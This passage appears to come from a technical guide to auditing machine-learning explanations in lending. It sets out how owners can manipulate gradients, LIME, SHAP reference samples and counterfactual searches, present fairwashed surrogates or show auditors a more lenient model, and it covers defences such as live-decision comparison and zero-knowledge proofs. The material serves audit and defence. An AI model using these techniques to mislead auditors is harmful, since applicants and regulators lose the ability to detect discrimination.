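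Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the inputs have D features but real inputs vary in only d independent directions. For any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives the same output for every real input and whose explanation is close to the target:

mean squared error between its explanation and the target ≤ d/D

This holds after scaling the attributions to lie between −½ and ½, and it covers the gradient, gradient times input and one version of LRP. Photographs have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so the limit on the error is low. For loan applications with 20 features that vary in 15 independent ways, the limit is 0.75 out of a largest possible error of 1, so the theorem guarantees an owner very little control over explanations of ordinary loan data. The lender in the example gained control by adding a redundant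 feature, so an auditor should ask why a model needs any feature that the others determine exactly.

In experiments on three sets of small images, Anders and colleagues altered networks so that their explanations resembled a picture of the number 42. The explanations' similarity to that picture was about 0.8 on the SSIM scale, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading explanations with the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

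Their defence keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. For the lender, this means moving income and tax together. Both models then get the same result, with 0.9 for gender, about 0.09 for income and about 0.03 for tax. The defence also held up considerably better than ordinary explanations when Anders and colleagues trained networks specifically to defeat it. Finding the right directions is difficult. For CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues describe larger images as computationally demanding and an unsolved case.

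### Surrogates that look fair

An owner can also leave an unfair model unchanged and present a surrogate model that matches most of its decisions but appears to follow fair rules. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Aïvodji and colleagues formalised this in 2019 under the name fairwashing. Researchers now use the word for any attempt to make an unfair model look fair.

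Fairwashing works because a surrogate with high fidelity can still hide most of a gap in approval rates, as Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem implies. An auditor can measure the distortion only by comparing the surrogate's decisions with the model's real ones.

Readers are unlikely to notice that an explanation is misleading. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani showed people different sets of rules that all closely imitated the same model. People trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender, and more when the rules mentioned features that seemed relevant to the task. One kind of rule could be swapped for the other because the features were correlated.

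### Counterfactuals that overstate the cost of a change

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues turned to counterfactual explanations in a 2021 workshop paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. Many methods look for a counterfactual by making small improvements until no further small step helps. The result can depend on where the search starts, so it may be far from the nearest change that would work.

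Researchers trained networks on the communities data for which a counterfactual search suggested changes of about the same size for a protected group as for everyone else, measured by the distance between the original record and the suggested one. Slightly altering the records of people outside the protected group then led the search to much smaller changes for them.

| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, records slightly altered |
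|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, favouring fewer changed features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The networks' accuracy was within 1% of that of ordinary networks, so an accuracy check would not have exposed them. With the first method, an owner could give favoured applicants advice that was 20 times easier to follow, while an auditor who used the unaltered records would see equal treatment.

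The table doesn't show how large a change the protected group would need after the same alteration. Small changes may exist for both groups, and the unfairness may come from the owner's choice of whose records to alter. Either way, an auditor can restart the search from many slightly different records and keep the smallest change that works. This method follows from the weakness, but the paper does not test it. It would also help honest lenders, whose applicants deserve to be told the smallest change that works.

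### Reference data that the owner selects

SHAP compares an applicant with a reference sample, and whoever selects the sample can influence the result. For the lender that openly deducts two points from applicants of one nationality, SHAP's attribution to nationality for such an applicant is −2 × (1 − s), where s is the share of the reference sample with that nationality. If the share is 10%, as in the population, the attribution is −1.8. At 55% it is −0.9, and if everyone in the sample has that nationality it is zero. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a small simulation, where narrowing the reference data to one group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

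A sample in which one nationality was five times too common would look suspicious. Laberge and colleagues, whose work Baniecki and Biecek summarise, studied a subtler manipulation. They selected people for the reference sample to change SHAP's overall ranking of features, while keeping the sample statistically close to the full data. A quick comparison of averages might therefore miss the selection. They manipulated SHAP more effectively than Baniecki and Biecek had in their own earlier work.

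The natural defence is to stop the owner from choosing the sample. The auditor can draw it at random from the records of all applications, or a regulator can fix the sampling rule before anyone computes an explanation. The argument for this defence is based on how SHAP works rather than on an experiment. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which Baniecki and Biecek list among the problems that published defences do not clearly address. Random sampling also gives no protection if the owner hands over incomplete records.

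### Combining LIME and SHAP

Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor might benefit from using both. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They first reproduced Slack and colleagues' results on the defendants' data, then measured how well the combination detected bias as the altered models got better at recognising artificial inputs. It detected the bias in more than 80% of cases until the models recognised these inputs quite accurately, after which its performance declined more gradually than LIME's.

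Chauhan and colleagues concede that they never built an attack against the combination, which limits the comparison. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values is also a poor way to combine them, because an owner has to manipulate only one of the two values to hide a feature. If race has a LIME value of 0 and a SHAP value of 0.3, the product is 0, and a harmless feature with values of 0.42 and 0.1 ranks first with 0.042. Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect, since two negative values give a positive product.

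An auditor would do better to run the methods separately and investigate whenever either one ranks a sensitive feature highly. The owner would then have to manipulate both results. This will cause more false alarms, but each requires only a further check.

### Comparing an auditor's answers with live decisions

All of these tests fail if the owner shows the auditor a different model from the one it deploys. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that auditors usually have to notify a platform in advance, so the platform can prepare a more lenient model for the audit and switch back afterwards. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) argues that no number of queries solves this if they all go through an interface the owner controls. The owner can make its false answers consistent with one another,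 so they look just like a fair model's answers.

Their remedy is a second source, such as the website that ordinary applicants use. They simulated an audit of an income model that approved women at 24% of the rate for men, when the legal test required at least 80%. To pass, the owner had to change about 32% of women's refusals to approvals in its answers to the auditor. For example, if the model approves 50% of men and 12% of women, this change raises the women's rate to 40%, which is 80% of the men's rate.

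The two sources rarely match perfectly. A live application might include a first name but not a gender, so the auditor has to infer the gender, and some mismatches will be the auditor's own errors. If the auditor is right with probability p and the owner falsifies a share γ of the answers, the expected rate of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In the simulation, p was 94.2%. Over 127 comparisons, an honest owner would produce about 7 mismatches, and an owner who falsified 32% of the answers would produce about 43. An auditor should almost always detect a difference that large, yet Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a detection rate of only 70% with 127 comparisons, and 100% with about 340. It is therefore uncertain how many comparisons an auditor needs, although both 127 and 340 are small numbers for a regulator.

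The method works only if the owner cannot tell the auditor from ordinary users and the estimate of p comes from a source other than the owner. An owner that supplies the estimate can exaggerate the expected errors enough to hide its false answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* similarly concludes that auditors should keep private what they already know about the right answers. Such comparisons have found discrepancies outside simulations. During the 2024 European elections, researchers noticed that the data TikTok provided through its research interface did not match what users saw.

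Comparing the decisions an auditor gets from a model with those applicants receive establishes that the auditor is examining the deployed model. Other tests' results are meaningful only if this is true. The comparison does not test explanations, and it would not expose the models that Slack and colleagues built, because those models give an auditor and an applicant the same answer to the same input.

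### Checking explanations from outside

Refused applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant, so checking it requires other people who fall inside that region. The number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest such region.

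If an explanation applies to one applicant in 10,000, finding 20 people to check it against takes about 200,000 applications. With more features, the number needed can be far larger. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple model for which any reasonably accurate linear explanation covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion.

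The result describes the worst case, and it doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not correspond to any region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that rules covering many people can be checkable when there are few features. The result also assumes that auditors cannot choose their cases. An auditor who can submit invented applications can place as many as needed in the region, but has to make them realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex models, only an auditor with greater access to the model can establish trust.

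### Proving that the owner followed the stated method

Owners often refuse that access because the model is a trade secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to verify an explanation while keeping the model secret. It works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can fix the explainer's settings in the same way.
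2. The applicant submits an application together with a random number. The lender combines this with a secret number of its own to generate LIME's altered copies, so neither side can choose the copies.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both came from the committed model and the stated method and reveals nothing else about the weights.
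4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

This prevents the owner from explaining one model while deciding with another, and from running LIME repeatedly until it returns a convenient explanation. On three credit and income datasets, the lender needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A version that starts from the nearest input with the opposite decision gives more informative explanations for people far from the threshold, but it took nearly five minutes. The models were very small, with two layers of 16 units or five to six decision trees, so a large network could take much longer.

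Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof does not make an explanation faithful. If a lender commits to a model like those of Slack and colleagues, the applicant will receive a correct proof of a misleading explanation. The proof also enforces whatever settings the lender committed to, so someone other than the lender should choose them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2025 attack that exploits one such setting in LIME, the neighbourhood, by showing auditors and affected people different ones. A public commitment to one neighbourhood would prevent this attack.

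### Whether explanations can work against an unwilling owner

Bordt and colleagues doubt that any repair will be enough. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an owner can choose a convenient explanation without tampering with anything. They found that four explanation methods gave clearly different attributions for the same person and model, and that each applicant in the German credit data had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. The owner can also choose among models. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. An examiner with access to the source code and training data would still not be able to tell which explanation was correct.

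They also argue that an examiner who cannot query the model cannot tell whether the explanations have anything to do with it. An examiner who can query it should test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations, since the owner will not supply any that reveal discrimination. The work of Slack and colleagues supports testing decisions directly. Their altered models misled LIME almost completely but still decided real defendants' cases by race alone, which anyone could have seen by counting the decisions for each race.

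However, much of the ambiguity disappears when someone other than the owner chooses the question. In the two-feature credit score example, only one attribution is correct once a regulator specifies the comparison. Bordt and colleagues recognize that the methods measure different things, but they object to the owner choosing among them. A rule that names the method, settings and reference sample removes that choice, and a cryptographic proof can then show that the owner followed the rule. The owner can still pick a model with more flattering explanations, but if they look better because the model relies less on race, they are true. If the models differ only on unrealistic inputs, sampling realistic ones should reduce the advantage of picking the more flattering model.

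Being able to query a model doesn't make explanations redundant either. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although its worst-case results were much less encouraging. The study leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so it supports using explanations that auditors compute themselves, not those supplied by an owner they distrust. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided that the examiner designs and runs them.

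Their argument is therefore strong against accepting an owner's explanation as evidence that its model is fair, but weaker against explanations of a verified model under settings the owner did not choose. Testing decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates, can expose a lender that discriminates, but it does not show a refused applicant which entry on the form to correct.

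## Weighing the results and reporting them

A lender that wants to tell refused applicants which entry to correct has to choose an explanation method, and the methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost none minded differences in the numbers themselves, because 24 of the 25 thought that different methods' numbers weren't comparable. They saw a disagreement when methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave a feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

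Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, the LIME and SHAP rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90, but the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

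Much of this disagreement arises because some methods measure slopes and others measure contributions. On data about US defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the last two. The two-feature credit score shows the same split.

Sarpong and Commey propose a way to check for such causes:

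1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in unknown features.
3. Give each method a larger sample, to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods match on all of this and still differ.

For the credit score, the disagreement between gradient times input and SHAP disappears at step 2, because gradient times input measures from zero and SHAP measures from the average applicant.

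### OpenXAI's comparison of six methods

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues used OpenXAI to compare the same six methods on seven real datasets and one artificial one, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each. The table shows some of their results for logistic regressions. The first two columns come from data on home-equity loans and the last from data on German loan applicants.

| Method | Top features that match the largest weights | Change in output when noise alters the top features (higher is better) | Instability, on a log scale (lower is better) |
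|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.076 | −0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0.076 | −0.78 |
| SmoothGrad | 100% | 0.076 | 8.87 |
| LIME | 91% | 0.076 | 9.59 |
| Gradient times input | 21% | 0.046 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 20% | 0.045 | 10.01 |
| Random numbers | 15% | 0.039 | 12.84 |

SHAP scores barely better than random numbers on the faithfulness test, which treats the model's weights as the right answer. Those weights are slopes, and a correct SHAP ranking need not match them. Integrated Gradients would normally fail too, so its perfect score suggests that OpenXAI used a version that leaves out the distance each feature has moved from the baseline. The noise test also favours slopes, as one would expect from Picard and colleagues' work on baselines.

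SmoothGrad and LIME score high on faithfulness but close to random on stability. Both rely on random samples, so their explanations can change even when the input doesn't, and the stability measure magnifies this change by dividing it by a tiny change in the input. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, which shares several authors with OpenXAI, had found SmoothGrad the most stable method on two of its three measures. Agarwal and colleagues state that their stability results apply to the settings they chose, so a lender can't assume the same ranking in its own settings.

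The fairness test compared men's and women's explanations by adding noise to the features rated unimportant in each explanation. The differences were largest for gradient times input and SHAP on the income data. Both methods also scored close to random explanations on this test, so the gap may partly reflect how strongly noise affects the model's output for each sex. Measuring the gap for random explanations would help check this.

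### Benchmarks from 2026

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found that the best explanation method depended on the kind of data. They built artificial data from which they could cleanly remove one component, and used the resulting drop in the model's output as the measure of that component's true importance. The table shows how closely each method's attributions matched those values, where 1 is a perfect match.

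| Method | Tables of data | Time series | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | not tested | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | not tested | 0.38 |
| SHAP | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| RISE | not tested | 0.52 | 0.34 |

LIME came last on images by this measure, but it came first, with 0.93, on a measure of whether a map ranks the relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. The gradient scored 0.50 on that second measure, no better than chance. The gradient did well on tables, but the data had only three features and one formula for the labels, so a loan form with 20 correlated features could give a different result.

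LIME's results also depend on the kind of function the model has learned. In the tests of *AGOP-IxG*, the correlation between LIME's ranking and the intended one was 0.70 when the labels followed a linear rule, but 0.23 when they depended on products of features. SHAP's fell less, from 0.64 to 0.47. The paper's own method had the highest correlation on all three artificial datasets and assigned the least importance to irrelevant features. The second result may be misleading, because the networks had probably learned to use some of those features. They fitted their noisy training labels perfectly but classified only about 85% of new cases correctly on the two harder datasets. If so, a method that filters out the irrelevant features hides part of what the network does. On real income and credit data, removing features and retraining the model gave similar results for all five methods.

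Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested feature ablation, SHAP and LIME on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output. For cases that every model predicted correctly, its average faithfulness was between 0.81 and 0.94, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues point out that the faithfulness measure works much like feature ablation, which inflates that method's score. The three methods scored about the same on a second measure, based on removing features in order of importance. LIME was generally the most stable, unlike in OpenXAI, but its stability is a poor reason to choose it because it was also the least faithful.

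The same measure can give different results for the same method on different datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP violated a faithfulness test in 6% of cases on housing data and 26% on wine data. LIME's rates were 6% and 20%.

### Testing the measures themselves

These conflicts raise the possibility that the measures are unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined them much as psychologists examine a personality test. They used one classifier of small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the classifier altogether. If a measure is reliable, different photographs should lead to similar rankings of the methods. They checked this with Krippendorff's alpha:

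α = 1 − (observed disagreement between rankings) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means every photograph gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

Low values mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next photograph. The measure isn't necessarily faulty, because one method may really explain images of frogs better and another images of ships.

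The order of removal mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked first, depending on the replacement colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods and gradient times input ranked last. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over those areas removes little information that the classifier needs. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network, not a general law.

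Later work gives similar results. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found moderate correlations between some faithfulness measures, but two measures correlated with none of the others. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution by Poppi and colleagues that scored better than leading methods on existing measures. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) found that none of ten measures gave perfect results, and recommends using only validated ones. It describes the local Lipschitz estimate as reliable, but that estimate measures stability, not faithfulness.

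### Choosing between two methods

Tomsett and colleagues advise using several measures, which is useful for finding weaknesses, but it would be a mistake to average the results or count how often each method scores best. Feature ablation could come first in such a count because several measures work the same way it does. An evaluator should choose the measure that matches the question before seeing any scores, and use the others to find where the preferred method fails. A method that can't beat random attributions on the chosen measure should be rejected. If two methods differ by no more than chance would produce, they are tied, and the evaluator can pick the one that needs less computation.

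The choice of method depends on the use. In an invented example, a lender has 900 applicants in one group and 100 in another, and compares two methods that explain decisions with surrogate models. Method A matches the lender's model for 95% of the larger group and 75% of the smaller, an average fidelity of 93%. Method B matches it for 90% of each group.

| | Wrong decisions explained, larger group | Wrong decisions explained, smaller group | Total |
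|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Method B | 90 | 10 | 100 |

**Debugging.** A developer looking for faults that affect many applicants can start with A, whose explanations are misleading less often overall. A false lead does little harm, because the developer can check it by changing the suspected feature and running the model again. If the complaints come from the smaller group, the developer should start with B. Before trusting either method, they should test it on models with and without a planted feature.

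**Notices to applicants.** A would explain the wrong decision to a quarter of the smaller group, but the lender knows what it decided and can catch every mismatch before sending a notice. It would then need another way to explain 70 decisions with A or 100 with B, which favours A. This check would miss a surrogate that reaches the right decision for the wrong reason, like the one that used postcode income. The important test is therefore to give refused applicants the values of people just above the approval threshold for the factors that the notice names, and check whether their scores rise enough. The lender should run this test separately for each group, using only refused applicants, because nobody else receives a notice. If A's reasons fail more often for the smaller group, the lender should choose B despite its lower average fidelity. It should also check that running the method twice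 gives the same reasons.

**Auditing a hostile owner.** Neither method gives reliable evidence about discrimination. If A's errors all turn approvals into refusals in the larger group and refusals into approvals in the smaller one, Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem implies that they distort the difference in approval rates by 5 + 25 = 30 points. B's errors can distort it by 10 + 10 = 20 points, so a surrogate with equal fidelity for both groups could still hide a 20-point disparity. The auditor should count the real decisions of the model in use, as Bordt and colleagues' argument implies. To look for the features behind a disparity, the auditor should rely only on explanations they compute themselves. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of explanation quality that needs no known right answer, and shows that it can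 detect fairwashing.

### Possible verdicts

An evaluator can accept a method only for a stated use, model and population. In the invented case, the lender might accept B for notices and restrict A to debugging. Restricting A to the larger group would be harder to defend, because the lender would be choosing how to explain a decision based on the applicant's group, which could be discriminatory.

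If no method passes, the lender can query the model directly. This works well for narrow questions, such as whether an extra £5,000 of income would change a decision, but takes many queries when many features have to change together.

The lender can also replace the model with one that people can understand without a post-hoc explanation. If a short points table predicts repayment almost as well as the neural network, it is probably the better choice, because its points are the decision rule and fidelity is no longer a concern. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models are often more accurate, and the lender can measure the difference by training both models and comparing their errors.

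Even with a simple model, a notice needs to state the comparison it uses, as the two-feature credit score showed. Supposedly interpretable models can also make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors, according to a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cited by Krishna and colleagues.

A points table can't write or summarise text, so for language models the alternative is to build explanations into training. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B. Besides learning from masked words, the model passes its internal representation through a layer of concepts that people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. The score for each possible output word is then an exact sum:

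score = contributions of the concepts + a remainder

The concepts came from a library of more than 33,000, which the developers used to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model. In training runs that spanned a thousandfold range of computation, adding concepts lowered performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale, and the developers' measures of interpretability improved.

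This is a strong answer to the claim that interpretability must require more resources as models grow, but it gives less assurance that the explanations will be useful. The sum would be exact even if the remainder made up most of it, so Madsen and colleagues require developers to report the remainder's size. A concept labelled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender, which would make its label misleading even though its contribution is numerically correct. They call this problem concept leakage. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

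Madsen and colleagues measure an input word's importance by masking it alone, so the result doesn't show how words act together, as they do in "superb, never dull". They also argue that a fixed set of concepts helps when equally accurate models give conflicting explanations. This gives every model the same vocabulary, but two training runs could still give the same concept different weights. Someone other than Steerling-8B's developers therefore still needs to test whether its explanations are complete and correctly labelled.

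### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attributions. It covers:

- the model and output
- what counts as a feature
- the baseline
- how the method treats missing features
- the path or sampling design
- the mathematical properties the method satisfies
- sample sizes and random seeds
- a randomisation check
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
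- the known failures that might apply

The checklist has no item for results by group, and it lists manipulation only among the known failures. An evaluator should add an item for each and state who chose the settings. The table shows how the invented lender might report its decision to use method B for notices.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which entries kept this applicant below the approval threshold? |
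| Model | The version now in use, identified by a published commitment; the output is the score, not the decision |
| Baseline | The average of applicants just above the threshold |
| Reference data | 500 approved applications that an outside auditor drew at random from last year's records |
| Settings and seeds | 5,000 altered copies per applicant; ten random seeds, with the same top reason in 97% of repeat runs |
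| Faithfulness test | Replacement values, distance of altered records from real ones, and the score for randomly chosen reasons |
| Results by group | Fidelity of 90% for both groups, with 95% confidence intervals of 88–92% for the 900 applicants and 84–96% for the 100; the same figures for refused applicants alone |
| Manipulation checks | Who chose the settings and when; how often the auditor's results matched live decisions; results with realistic inputs only |
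| Verdict | Accepted for notices, not for measuring discrimination; repeat the tests after any retraining |

The interval for the smaller group is wide enough that B's true fidelity there could be 6 points lower. A reader who saw only "90% for both" would not know about this uncertainty.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must describe, where relevant, the system's ability to explain its output and its performance for specific groups. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.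 This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 13 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so delaying Article 13 would not automatically delay Article 86. Lenders should check the amended text for the dates that apply to them.

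In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Regulation B's official interpretation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender should test the short list of reasons it gives. The interpretation also requires the lender to disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, so the lender cannot substitute a more plausible one.

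Neither law sets a minimum fidelity, so a lender that uses method B must itself justify why 90% is enough and what it does for the other 10%.
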